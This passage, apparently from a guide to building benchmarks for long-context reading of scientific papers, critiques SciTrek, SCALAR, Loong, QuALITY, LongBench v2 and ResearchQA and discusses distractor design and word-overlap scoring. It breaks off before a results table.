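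For each collection they made a small database from the records of Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers. One table has each article's title, the number of words in the title, the number of authors and the number of references. A second has the authors' names and their positions in the author list, and a third shows which articles in the collection cite which others. Li and colleagues wrote 387 templates for queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, and picked ten at random for each collection. One of the resulting queries is

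SELECT SUM(title_word_count) FROM articles WHERE reference_count = 60

One query selects the articles with exactly 60 references and adds up the words in their titles. For one collection, the answer was 13. A language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then turned the query into a question in plain English. The model under test gets the question and the full text of the articles, but not the database. The procedure produced 2,121 test questions and 19,543 training questions.

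The answer is exact for the database query, but the English question may differ slightly in meaning from the query. To check this, Li and colleagues had three people answer each of 120 questions from the database tables. At least two of the three gave the database's answer to 83.3% of the questions. For questions about relations between articles, the figure was 73.7%, and three of those 19 questions were ambiguous. The check could not reveal errors in Semantic Scholar's records, because the annotators saw only those records, not the articles. If Semantic Scholar has missed a reference, a model that correctly counts the references listed in the article gets no credit.

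### Models' scores and errors on SciTrek

Li and colleagues gave models either the full articles or only the database tables, which average about 2,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly:

| Model | Articles, 64,000 tokens | Articles, 128,000 tokens | Tables for the 64,000-token collections | Tables for the 128,000-token collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
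| o4-mini | 61.0 | 46.5 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 53.3 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7 | 26.0 | 91.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 11.7 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 5.4 | 3.2 | 29.8 | 21.2 |

The first three models reason before they answer. They got most questions right when they had the tables, so their difficulty was mostly in getting the facts out of the articles. Li and colleagues read 200 reasoning traces from three open models and found sensible plans but many wrong counts, especially of references. GPT-4.1, which can read a million tokens, scored 2.5% at that length.

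Some of the low scores come from the test conditions. Li and colleagues told the models that don't reason by default to reply with only the answer, and sorting or adding up a list is hard without writing anything down. They also limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 512 tokens of reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 2.1% and 7.2% at the two shorter lengths, but 30.8% in a later study by the same group, probably because it could reason first. All these models now have stronger successors.

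Questions about reference counts and citation relations were the hardest. Li and colleagues also conclude that models struggle with "not" and "never", but relations between articles may be a bigger obstacle than negation. Of the 132 questions with negation, 94 involve these relations, and o4-mini got only 5.3% of those right. It got 60% on 15 others that combine filtering with a calculation such as a sum, which is about the same as its overall score on SciTrek.

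Further training helped, though mainly on shorter collections. After reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 3.1% to 22.5% on collections of up to 128,000 tokens, but only from 0.2% to 2.0% on longer ones.

Li, Saparina and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning*, got much larger gains by training on a short substitute first. They replaced an average of 83,018 tokens of articles with 659 tokens of metadata, trained a model to reason from the metadata, and then trained it to reproduce its successful reasoning when given the full articles. Qwen3-4B rose from 30.8% to 46.5% and Gemma3-4B from 3.0% to 43.7%. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, almost 60 times as many, scored 48.8%. If this training can bring small models so close to a much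 larger one, SciTrek probably tests a fairly narrow skill.

Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to other tasks. In the original study, Qwen2.5-7B's best score after training on SciTrek was 38.4% on LongBench v2, up from 34.3%, and 39.3 on Loong, up from 33.3. But the two gains came from different training methods, and the four-point gain on LongBench v2, which has 503 questions, could be chance.

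### SCALAR's missing citations

A citation already records an expert's judgment about which document a statement depends on. In *SCALAR*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use citations as an answer key. They remove one citation from a paper accepted at ICLR and ask a model to choose the missing reference from four candidates, all from that paper's reference list. In a second task, they remove four citations and ask the model to match four candidates to the gaps. They leave out citations that share a bracket with others, because more than one candidate might fit.

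They adjust the difficulty through the kind of citation and the choice of candidates:

| Level | Text around the missing citation | Wrong candidates | What the model sees of each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Names a method, model or dataset | Random references | The full paper |
| Medium | Describes the cited work without naming it | Random references | The full paper |
| Hard | Describes the cited work without naming it | References from the same section | The body, without title, abstract, introduction or conclusion |

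Each year's papers yield 600 questions, and most inputs are between 60,000 and 80,000 tokens long. On the multiple-choice task, GPT-5 averaged 96%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93%, GPT-4o 72% and Llama 3.1 8B 25%, the same as guessing. Two doctoral students in computer science got 28 and 26 of 30 questions right, an average of 90%. Thirty questions are too few to rank people against the best models, but people evidently no longer have an advantage on the multiple-choice task.

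Scores on the task with four missing citations are far lower, at 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39% for GPT-5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having to predict four citations at once, but that explanation seems insufficient. GPT-5 got 99% of the easy multiple-choice questions right, so if it solved each gap separately, it should fill four easy gaps correctly about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). It scored 44% on the easy questions from 2024 and 35% on those from 2025, and for 2025 it did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones. A fault in the items or the scoring would explain this pattern better than a limit of the model, although Wang and colleagues don't report one. Until someone checks for such a fault, these scores are weak evidence that the task is difficult.

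SCALAR's papers can be replaced every year with little effort, which protects it from models that have memorized older ones. To show why this is needed, SCALAR gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the text before a missing citation and checked whether the continuation contained the cited author's name. Both models did this much more often for papers from earlier years than for those from 2025. But newer papers also cite newer work, so the models may have known less about the cited authors, not the citing papers. Using new papers doesn't remove knowledge of cited authors. If "BERT" appears right before the gap, a model that knows who made BERT can name them without having seen the citing paper.

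Wang and colleagues also ran what amounts to a partial-input test, and found that many of their questions can be answered without most of the input. On 50 questions of the easy type, GPT-4o mini scored 86% when it received only the section around the gap and the four candidates' titles and abstracts, and 80% when it received all five papers in full. On questions with descriptive citations and similar candidates, it scored 58% with the partial input and 50% with the full papers. These differences could be chance, but the full papers gave it no advantage. Qwen2.5-7B did much worse with the full papers, scoring 42% on the easy type compared with 88% on the partial input.

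In over 70% of the 72 errors that Wang and colleagues examined, the model picked a paper on a similar subject. They describe citation matching as a narrow part of academic reasoning and state that SCALAR doesn't evaluate synthesis or the tracking of arguments.

### Loong and the rule that every document matters

A different team, also led by a Wang, designed Loong so that a model that skips a document should get the answer wrong. They supply an average of 11 documents per question and spread the evidence over them, except in the 250 "spotlight locating" questions, which each need only one document. The rest are 300 comparisons, 641 clustering questions and 409 chains of reasoning. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 74 out of 100 on locating, 58 on chains, 51 on comparisons and 44 on clustering, where only 9% of its answers were perfect.

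Research papers supply 400 of the 1,600 questions, all about citations. In 270 of them, the model gets the title of one paper and has to list which of the other papers that paper cites and which cite it. In the other 130, the model has to find the longest chain in which each paper cites the one before it. Wang and colleagues looked up citations through Semantic Scholar and found the chains with scripts that read the papers' bibliography files. The scripts produced the right answers without interpreting the papers' content, although Wang and colleagues write that the chain task requires a model to "accurately understand each paper's content".

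So none of the questions in Loong's academic part are about a method, a result or a conclusion. In March 2026, *SPD-RAG* still described Loong as especially demanding, with modest scores even for strong models, but newer models that search the text themselves now average around 80 or more on the whole benchmark.

### What a short program could solve

For the citation questions, a program could search each of 11 papers for the titles of the other ten, which takes 110 searches. A few more lines of code would then find the longest citation chain. Line breaks, shortened titles and reference styles that leave out titles would cause some errors. SciTrek defines the task the same way in one of its prompts, which instructs a model to check whether one article's title occurs in the text of another.

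Li and colleagues also tested something close to such a program on SciTrek. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B turned each question back into a query and ran it on the true tables, which gave the right answer 87 to 91% of the time, even for collections of a million tokens. When the model first had to extract the titles, authors and references from the articles, it was right only 26 to 38% of the time. Extraction errors compound quickly, so if a program reads each article correctly 85% of the time and a question depends on seven articles, it gets all seven right only 32% of the time. A stronger model would make fewer errors, and anyone with access to Semantic Scholar can skip the extraction.

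| Task | What might solve it without understanding the papers |
|---|---|
| SciTrek, counts of authors, references and title words | A query on the papers' metadata |
| SciTrek, citation relations | A search for each title in the other papers |
| Loong, academic part | The same search, plus a few lines of code for chains |
| SCALAR, easy level | Often a search of the candidates' titles for the name next to the gap |
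| SCALAR, medium and hard levels | No simple word search, though matching by meaning may often work |

A task that a program can solve may still be worth giving to a language model, because people do ask assistants to count things across a stack of papers, and an answer of 58 references when there are 60 is a real error. But the result depends heavily on whether the model is allowed to run code. SciTrek tests careful reading and bookkeeping over a long input if the model can't run code, but mostly tests its ability to write a short program that handles messy text if it can. Scores should therefore be published with a description of the tools the model had.

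### Aggregation and synthesis

Aggregation means looking up the same kind of fact in many places and combining the results by a rule stated in the question, such as counting them or taking the largest. Finding the highest number of authors on any of seven papers meets the literal definition of synthesis, because no single passage gives the answer. But the reader can look up the seven numbers in any order, and none of them changes what another means. In question B, by contrast, the 40,000 training examples in the method section change what the 4.1-point gain in the abstract means.

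Qin and colleagues found that SciTrek's evidence is broad and highly dispersed, but independent lookups add no reasoning depth. Some SciTrek questions have dependent steps, such as finding the articles with 60 references before adding up the number of words in their titles, but these steps are still bookkeeping. A reader can find the title and authors on an article's first page and the references at its end, and never has to read about the experiments.

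Li and colleagues now describe SciTrek more modestly and more accurately than they first did. In the first version of their paper, they described it as a test of "long-context reasoning" whose questions require "information aggregation and synthesis". In the 2026 revision, they call it a benchmark for "long-context numerical reasoning" and list among its limitations that the questions target "surface-level article metadata".

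They still defend the questions as a test of basic skills. In the first version, they argued that a model that struggles with simple filtering and sorting is unlikely to succeed at harder analysis. In the revision, they add that questions from *LongBench v2*, Loong and a benchmark named OpenScholar rely on the same operations. One of these questions, whether Apple or Samsung depends more on phone sales, requires filtering and arithmetic.

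Their argument works better for long literature surveys than for questions about one paper. Finding out how many of 50 trials had a control group requires reliable counting. Question B needs three numbers and a subtraction, so a model that loses track of a long reference list may still answer it correctly. Perfect counting may not prevent a model from answering 4.1, because nothing in SciTrek requires it to check whether a comparison is fair.

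### Putting findings into the database

Designers can also apply this method to the contents of documents, not only their metadata. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built its database from values in financial, real-estate and university documents with many tables. These aren't research papers, but a designer could treat experimental results the same way. Three language models extracted each value several times, and Lu and colleagues kept only values on which a clear majority of the extractions agreed. People who checked samples from two of the four sets of documents initially agreed with 94% and 99% of the extractions, and a second check found the models right in every disputed case.

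One of the hard questions asks for the average graduation rate of universities that admit fewer than half their applicants, and then for which of those universities exceed the average by more than 15 points. This question has more steps than most questions about authors, and the facts matter to someone choosing a university, but it is still aggregation because the question specifies the whole calculation.

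Unlike SciTrek, which started with queries, Lu and colleagues wrote the questions first, partly with a language model's help, and then had a model translate them into queries. Lu and colleagues describe the answers as completely accurate, but this depends on the model having translated the questions correctly, and the check covered only the extracted figures.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% on collections of up to 128,000 tokens and 50.7% at a million. A system that gave the model retrieved passages scored 55.9% and 17.4% at those lengths, and 1.2% at ten million tokens, where it retrieved fewer passages than there were documents and so could not have supplied all the evidence. A human expert with 90 minutes per question got nine of 12 right at the shortest length and six at a million tokens, and ran out of time or gave up on every question at four million. Since the same kinds of question recur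 at every length, the growing amount of text seems to cause most of the decline.

Another way to get computable content is to add invented material to a set of real papers. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) introduces PaperTrail, a test built on 1,246 real preprints from 2026 about exoplanets, long-context machine learning and quantum error correction. Each "trail" consists of two invented papers and eight or nine invented passages inserted into six or seven real papers, and a model has to find and connect the facts in them. Other papers fill the rest of the context, which holds 25 to 30 papers in total at 512,000 tokens and up to 465 at ten million.

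One invented paper presents AlloKV, a method that caps how much a model stores about earlier text. The cap grows as the 0.43 power of the context length, so doubling the context raises it by about 35%. A question designer could therefore ask for a number that no passage states. But the made-up name is also an ideal search term that a model could use to get from one planted passage to the next.

To generate questions that need synthesis, a designer can have experts derive a fact from each paper and put that into the database. Suppose that two more invented papers also present rerankers, and an expert has worked out for all three what remains of the gain with equal training data, as in question B:

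| Paper | Gain claimed in the abstract (points) | Gain with equal training data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Second | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Software can now generate the question "Which reranker helps most when the baseline has the same training data?" and compute the answer, which is the second reranker. A model that only collects the claimed gains will choose the first. The question combines the papers by simple aggregation, but deriving each fact in the comparison requires synthesis.

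The expert's work on 20 such papers would be enough to write questions about 15,504 different sets of five. But all those questions would rely on the same 20 derived gains, so a model that misreads one paper would repeat the error across many questions. The designer should therefore base the margin of error on the number of papers, not the number of questions.

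## Writing wrong options and misleading passages

The question of which reranker helps most with equal training data can mislead models that only collect the claimed gains. Many test designers mislead such models on purpose, some by writing wrong answer options that attract a reader who only matches text, and others by adding misleading passages to the text itself. Both the options and the passages are called distractors. A wrong option gives such a reader something to choose without changing the paper, while a misleading passage changes what the reader finds when looking for the answer.

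### Four options for question B

A good wrong option is an answer that someone would reach by matching text or by getting one step of the reasoning wrong. An option that nobody would reach only improves the odds of guessing. The right option should not repeat the paper's wording, or a model could choose it simply because it resembles the text. Question B, which asks how much of the reranker's gain remains with equal training data, could have these options:

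| Option | How a reader gets it | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 points | Copies the gain from the abstract | Matches text and ignores the difference in training data |
| 3.4 points | Subtracts 71.2 from 74.6 | Finds the right row, but works out what the extra data adds |
| 0.2 points | Subtracts 75.1 from 75.3 | Uses the row for 80,000 examples instead of 40,000 |
| 0.7 points | Subtracts 74.6 from 75.3 | None |

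All three wrong options come from numbers in the paper. A model can work backwards from the options by subtracting pairs of numbers until a result matches one of them. If 0.7 were the only option it could reach this way, it would find the answer without working out which comparison is fair.

A single wrong answer reveals little because the model may have guessed, but over many questions guesses should spread evenly across the wrong options. Suppose each question has three wrong options, one of them copied from the paper, and a model gets 90 of 200 questions wrong. Guessing would lead it to pick the copied option about 30 times, so if it picks that option 70 times, it is probably matching text. Writers can make this count only if they record which error leads to each wrong option.

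Options written in words need more care. For the looser version of question B (whether the improvement comes from the reranker itself), a wrong option could be "Yes, the reranker raises accuracy by 4.1 points", which reuses words from the abstract. The right option could be "Mostly not, because the older system nearly catches up once it has as many examples to learn from".

### How options give the answer away

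The right option in that last example is more than twice as long as the wrong one. Writers easily fall into this habit because the right option has to be strictly true, so they add qualifications to it. A designer can check for this by picking the longest option for every question and seeing whether that gets more than 25% right, the score expected from guessing among four options.

The numerical options also have a flaw. Since 0.7 and 3.4 add up to 4.1, someone who has never seen the paper might suspect that 4.1 is the total gain and the answer is one of its two parts. That raises the chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in two. Replacing 3.4 with 6.3, the result of using the row for 10,000 examples, would remove the clue, but the designer would no longer learn which models confuse the two parts.

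The position of the right option can also help a guesser. In *LongBench v2*, the right answer is A for about 19% of the questions, B for 25%, C for 30% and D for 26%. The team calls this relatively even, but a model that always answers C would score 30%. Chance alone would rarely produce such an imbalance across 503 questions, and shuffling the options would have prevented it.

A model can also learn to pick the right option if it is always the one that sounds least like the paper. Ideally, an option's resemblance to the paper gives no information about whether it is right. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) came close to this with 6,737 four-option questions about stories and magazine articles. Choosing the option that shared the largest proportion of its words with the article was right only 26.6% of the time.

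But QuALITY's options contained other clues to the right answer. The best model that saw only the question and the options scored 43.3%, compared with 55.4% for the same model with excerpts from the article. It had trained on other QuALITY questions and on school English exams, so it could have learned what right answers tend to look like. Pang and colleagues had largely used different writers for the training and test questions, so the model was not just recognizing one person's style. They suggest that the difference may be small because models made poor use of the text. That could also be true, but a score 18 points above chance without the article suggests that many wrong options were implausible.

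An average can hide this problem. Without the documents, GPT-4o scored 33.1% on LongBench v2 overall but 40.0% on questions about a single document, where it scored only 48.6% with the document. On questions about several documents, it scored 25.6% without them and 44.0% with them. The LongBench v2 team suspects that the models had seen some of the documents in training. Implausible wrong options would also raise scores without the documents, and testing the model on the options alone, without the question, would help to distinguish the two causes. A model that still beats chance is probably responding to how the writers phrased the options, since it has little other information.

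A wrong option can also turn out to be right. Suppose question B had the option "no gain that one could distinguish from chance". If the paper reports one run of each system and no margin of error, a statistician could defend that answer against 0.7. The more tempting a wrong option is, the more likely it is to be defensible. In QuALITY, individual readers judged the harder questions answerable and unambiguous slightly less often than the easier ones (92.8% against 95.1%). Pang and colleagues discarded 883 of their 7,620 questions because readers did not agree on an answer or found the question faulty.

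### Readers with 45 seconds to search

Pang and colleagues wanted questions that readers couldn't answer by skimming or searching for a word. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read whole articles averaging 5,159 tokens and write ten questions about each. They then tested every question on five people, who saw the question and options first, had 40 seconds to skim the article or search it for keywords, and then had another 5 seconds to choose an answer.

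A question counted as hard, and its writer earned a bonus, if most of the five got it wrong while others who read the whole article without a time limit agreed on the answer. About half of the questions (3,360) met this standard. In a sample, new readers who took their time correctly answered 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the rest. The best model of 2021 scored 46.7% on the hard questions.

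The time limit shows that quick searching fails, but not why. Readers without a time limit estimated how much of the article each question required. They judged that at least a third was necessary in 26.1% of ratings for hard questions and 21.7% for easy ones. The gap is small, and the readers' estimates agreed poorly. A hurried reader can miss even an answer contained in one sentence if that sentence and the question use different words.

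*QuALITY* also contains many questions that a short passage can answer. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tests that reused 202 of the questions, found that most questions in QuALITY can be solved by extracting paragraphs. In another of Pang and colleagues' experiments, software picked the roughly 300 words of each article that most resembled the correct answer, and a model given only those excerpts scored 78.3%. They note that people scored 15 points higher and conclude that the questions require reasoning over the whole article. But the result suggests that 300 words are enough for many questions, though how many is unclear because excerpts chosen to resemble the right answer also hint at which option is right.

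To test questions about papers, a designer could give experts a search box and about a minute per question. Question A would fail this test, but Question B would probably pass. The experts' wrong answers to Question B would be informative because most of them should be 4.1.

### Experts, models and time limits in LongBench v2

LongBench v2 combined screening by people with screening by models. Its 97 writers, who were students or graduates of leading universities, wrote four-option questions about documents they had read or used themselves. They had instructions to avoid questions that need only simple retrieval and questions that require counting to large numbers or much outside knowledge. The guidance on wrong options was little more than "Try to include distractors in the option design to avoid guessing correctly".

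Each question then had to get past two checks:

- GPT-4o mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash tried to answer it. If all three succeeded, it went back to the writer.
- An expert reviewer tried to answer it and could search the files. If the reviewer succeeded within three minutes, it also went back. After 15 minutes, the reviewer could give up.

Writers earned 100 yuan for each accepted question, and 50 more if at least two of the models failed and the reviewer could not solve it within ten minutes. The team later checked 70 questions and found two with faulty answers, so they estimate an error rate of about 3%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

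People often cite the reviewers' overall accuracy, 53.7%, as the human score. This is slightly too low because the same reviewers also filtered the questions, sending back those they answered correctly and quickly. At this stage, reviewers returned 7% of submissions for being too easy. If those had been kept and counted as correct, human accuracy would have been roughly 57%.

The split into easy and hard questions distorts the comparison between people and models much more. People score 100% on the easy questions and 25.1% on the hard ones. According to the *LongBench v2* leaderboard, the easy set includes only questions that people answered correctly within ten minutes. So when a model beats people on the hard set, it does so on questions chosen largely because a person failed them.

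Ninety-four of the questions are about academic texts (papers and textbooks). Reviewers got 50% right on the 44 questions about one text, and 22% on the 50 questions about several texts, which is no better than guessing. The texts for the second group have a median length of 27,000 words, which takes nearly two hours to read, and the reviewers spent a median of about six minutes. A quick search was therefore not enough, but it is unclear from these results whether the questions needed synthesis or just more time.

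When LongBench v2 came out in December 2024, the best model was OpenAI's o1-preview, with 57.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 63.3% in 2025. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team listed 69.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 67.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.3% for its own Qwen3.8-Max. With 503 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points, so these three are effectively tied.

The options also help a model that runs its own searches. Belcak and colleagues told their models to search for the names and claims that each option depends on, read the surrounding text and verify. Four options supply four sets of search terms that an open question would not. On question B, a search for "4.1" finds the abstract, while a search for "0.7" finds nothing. This is another reason to base the correct option on something the paper does not state.

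### Keeping the questions that a model missed

A quick way to make a benchmark look difficult is to run a model on many questions and keep only the ones it gets wrong, but this makes comparisons with other models unfair. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 45 that both get right. If the designer keeps only the 40 questions that the first model missed, the first model will score 0% and the second 37.5% (15 of 40), although they were equally accurate on the full set.

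Such filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong reference answer. If the answer key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 80% of the sound questions right will miss 194 of them and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones. About 13% of the questions the designer keeps are then faulty, compared with 3% before filtering. A better model may score lower on the faulty questions, because it gives more answers that are correct but don't match the key.

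Pang and colleagues considered selecting questions that models got wrong, but decided against it. Models in 2021 did so badly on their questions that the writers would have learned little from a wrong answer, and the resulting test might have been less useful for evaluating other models. They used hurried readers instead, which let the writers think about what another person would find difficult.

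LongBench v2 sent a question back only if all three screening models got it right, which is a milder rule than keeping only the questions that models got wrong. There is also little sign that the screening put those models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini, one of the three, scored 29.3%, close to the scores of two small models that took no part in the screening, Llama 3.1 8B (30.0%) and Qwen2.5-7B (27.0%). GPT-4o, from the same developer as GPT-4o mini, had the highest score of any model that answered directly. However, small models may make many of the same mistakes, in which case the screening lowered all their scores.

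Question selection can also favour a model. Qin and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 3.7 Flash could answer from the marked evidence, which may have removed questions that other models could answer and Gemini models could not.

A designer who needs to filter questions can use several models from different developers and leave those models out of the published ranking. It also helps to publish scores on a random sample of questions drawn before filtering. If the models rank differently on the two sets, the filter is the likely cause.

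### Misleading passages from SQuAD to Context Rot

Misleading passages predate long-context benchmarks. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to the end of paragraphs from SQuAD, a set of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs. They made each sentence by changing some of the names and numbers in a question and turning it into a statement with a false answer. For a question about which quarterback played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, they added that quarterback Jeff Dean wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A model that had correctly answered John Elway then answered Jeff Dean.

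The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75% to 36% when Jia and Liang added sentences to the paragraphs. The added sentences did not contradict the paragraphs, so the right answers had not changed. Jia and Liang also trained a model on paragraphs altered in this way. It did well on similar paragraphs, but did almost as badly as before when they moved the added sentence to the start and used new false answers, apparently because it had learned where the added sentence usually appeared.

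*LV-Eval* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, applied the idea to texts of 16,000 to 256,000 words. GPT-4 wrote statements resembling the fact needed to answer a question, people corrected any that conflicted with that fact, and the team inserted the statements in the text. The team also replaced keywords and phrases throughout some texts, so that an answer based on a model's memory of the original would be wrong. In the invented paper, a confusing fact for question A might be "An earlier version of the reranker reached an accuracy of 73.8 percent". A replacement might change the dataset's name wherever it occurs.

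Kinderman and colleagues tested their method of selecting passages on two of LV-Eval's English parts. At 256,000 words, a model given only the selected passages had an F1 of 54.7, compared with 50.0 when given the whole text. They attribute such gains to the removal of distractors, by which they mean any text that isn't evidence. Because their method removes irrelevant text along with the confusing facts, the gain does not show how much the confusing facts lowered the score.

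Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) varied the number of distractors. Chroma sells search software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models do worse on long inputs. The company tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on simple tasks with inputs of increasing length. For the distractor test, it hid the answer to a question in a long text with zero, one or four distractors. The long texts came from essays by the investor Paul Graham and from research papers, which makes this one of the few such experiments to use scientific text. One question asked for the best writing tip from a college classmate, and one of its distractors gave a tip from a college professor.

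According to The Decoder, a technology news site, even one distractor noticeably reduced models' success and four reduced it further, though some did more harm than others. Claude models often declined to answer, while GPT models tended to give wrong but plausible answers. Benchmarks that count both as failures don't show this difference, which matters because a reader who gets no answer knows to check the paper.

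Instructions can change how often a model declines to answer. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) planted invented facts in a long text and asked four models about them. When GPT-5 mini was told to say so if the answer was not in the text, it found 72% of the stated facts in its longest inputs, down from 89%. A designer who compares results with and without distractors should therefore use the same instructions about missing answers in both conditions.

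The size of the effect depends heavily on the surrounding text. Jain and Velingker's scattered near misses did far more harm among random strings than among words from real documents. Papers are closer to the second case, though their tables and repeated claims might make some distractors more effective. Modarressi and colleagues' misleading sentence about Dresden is another reason not to assume that the effect is the same size everywhere.

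### Inserted text that stands out

An inserted passage only works if it seems to belong. A sentence about writing tips stands out in a physics paper, and a model may treat it as suspicious or important for that reason alone. An inserted sentence can also stand out by naming a dataset that appears nowhere else, using a different number of decimal places or interrupting an argument. It can also contradict the paper. If it gives the baseline as 74.9 percent with 40,000 examples and the table lists 74.6, question B has two defensible answers.

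Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tried to avoid this problem by writing facts that suited their text, the novels of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*. The facts were invented and concerned fictional characters, so the models could not have known them in advance. However, the researchers summarized the novels to get texts of different lengths, so some of the text around the facts was no longer Balzac's prose.

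In Chroma's tests, models were better at finding a planted sentence when the other sentences were in random order, although it might be expected to stand out more in a well-ordered text. Nobody has a good explanation for this yet. To check whether an inserted sentence stands out, a designer can show people ten sentences from the altered paper, including the inserted one, and ask which one does not belong. If people pick the inserted sentence much more often than one time in ten, it needs rewriting.

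The simplest solution is to use misleading passages that the paper already contains. The invented paper's abstract is a very good distractor for question B because it was written to be noticed. Related-work sections quote other systems' results, and appendices often repeat an experiment with different settings. A writer who finds such passages first, and then writes a question to which they suggest a wrong answer, doesn't have to insert anything.

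### Whether distractors test synthesis or careful matching

Most of the distractors described here test whether a reader carefully matches the question to the text. A model can reject Jeff Dean just by detecting that the added sentence is about the Champ Bowl and a jersey number, and it can reject the professor's tip by detecting the word "professor". In both cases, one sentence contains the answer and another resembles it, so a reader who carefully compares each with the question will choose correctly without combining information from different sentences.

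The results are therefore more informative when a model fails, because a model misled by the professor's tip was relying on resemblance, while a model that avoids it may have been relying on a closer resemblance. The same is true of the confusing fact for question A, which a model can reject from the phrase "an earlier version" alone.

The best guide to what a distractor tests is what a reader needs in order to reject it. Suppose the invented paper's discussion section contained the sentence "The new ranking method accounts for the full improvement of 4.1 points". Nothing in that sentence is suspicious. To see that it is wrong, a reader has to take the size of the training set from the method section and compare the accuracies at that size, which is the same work that question B requires. The paper still supports only one answer, because the sentence is the authors' interpretation and their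 own table refutes it.

The same test applies to wrong options. To reject 4.1 in question B, a reader has to know that the two systems had different amounts of training data. By contrast, a question about what explains most of the reranker's gain might offer the options "a larger model", "longer training", "a better search step" and "more training data". If the authors state that they kept the model size, training time and search step the same for both systems, a model answering the question can eliminate the first three options with three lookups and pick "more training data" without looking at the appendix table.

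Writers can prevent this by including at least one wrong option that no single passage can rule out. For each question, they would list the passages a reader needs to reject each wrong option, just as they list the evidence for the right one. If a reader can reject every wrong option using one passage for each, the question should be classed as a lookup, even if many experts fail to answer it in 15 minutes.

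## Scoring answers so that copied text does not earn full marks

A scoring rule that rewards copying from the abstract defeats the purpose of a question that requires information from three sections and a subtraction. This happens most easily when the rule compares words, because a wrong answer about the right subject usually shares many words with the reference answer.

### How word overlap rewards a wrong answer

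Token F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer to question B is "The gain shrinks to 0.7 points" and a model answers "The gain rises to 4.1 points". Scoring software usually drops articles, which leaves five words in each answer. They share three ("gain", "to" and "points"), so precision and recall are both 3/5 and F1 is 0.6. A model that correctly answers "0.7" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/5, so its F1 is 0.33, just over half the wrong answer's score.

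ROUGE-L, a common alternative, applies the same idea to the longest series of words that both answers contain in the same order. Here that series is "gain to points", so the wrong answer scores 0.6 again. Shortening the reference answer helps only if it becomes very short. Even against the two-word reference "0.7 points", the answer "4.1 points" gets an F1 of 0.5.

Researchers still use these scores for questions about papers. *ScholarStack* (2026), a system from Alibaba that turns papers into reusable records of facts, was tested with token F1 on QASPER. Given the full text, the underlying model scored 0.660 on answers that annotators had copied from the paper and 0.270 on answers they had written in their own words. F1 can't show whether the lower score comes from wrong answers or from correct answers in different words.

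For PeerQA, *ScholarStack* compared model answers with both the authors' written replies and the marked evidence. A model that copied the evidence word for word would get a perfect ROUGE-L score on the second comparison. The model given the full text scored 0.155 against the replies and 0.205 against the evidence, so its answers were closer to the paper's wording than to the authors' replies.

*Local-to-Global Sentence-Level Graph Reranking for Scientific Synthesis* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ROUGE-L on QASA to compare ten ways of selecting text for a model. The scores ranged only from 17.2 to 20.4 out of 100, so they give little indication of which method led to more correct answers. For questions that need several papers, the paper uses rubrics instead.

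### ResearchQA and its citation rules

Saba Imran and Debanjum Singh Solanky considered ROUGE for *ResearchQA* but rejected it because it rewards surface overlap. Their benchmark, from May 2026, has 6,211 questions about 494 open-access papers in eight fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, the expected answers and the lists of supporting quotes. There are four types of question:

- Lookup questions, such as what the sample size was, have their answer in one passage.
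- Comprehension questions ask about themes, methods or implications, and usually draw on one section.
- Multi-hop questions need evidence from at least two distant sections, for example to check whether a caveat in the discussion undermines a headline claim.
- False-premise questions assume something untrue about the paper or ask about something it doesn't cover, such as the placebo group in a study that had none.

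The model under test has to support its answer with quotes. Its section coverage is

required sections from which it cites an accepted passage / required sections

For each required section, the answer key usually lists two or three accepted passages, and citing any one of them is enough. If question B requires the abstract, the method section and the appendix, a model that cites only the abstract and the appendix gets 2/3 for coverage. Accepting any of several passages is fairer than requiring one particular quote, but the alternatives have to come from the same section. A model that cites the conclusion instead of the abstract for the reranker's accuracy would lose a third of its coverage, even though both sections give the same figure.

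A separate check searches the paper's text for each quote, after correcting for PDF extraction errors such as broken words. An invented quote on the right subject fails this check, though it might pass a comparison by embeddings.

For the invented paper, a false-premise question could be "Why does the reranker become less accurate with 80,000 training examples?" The paper includes no such experiment. A model gets full marks if it declines to answer or if all its quotes are real, and none if it invents a quote. So a model could accept the false premise, make up a reason, add two real quotes and still get full marks. An earlier rule accepted only quotes from a fixed list, and changing it raised scores by about 65 points for the same answers.

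Imran and Solanky ran eight models on 100 of the questions. A Gemini model also graded each answer from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy and completeness:

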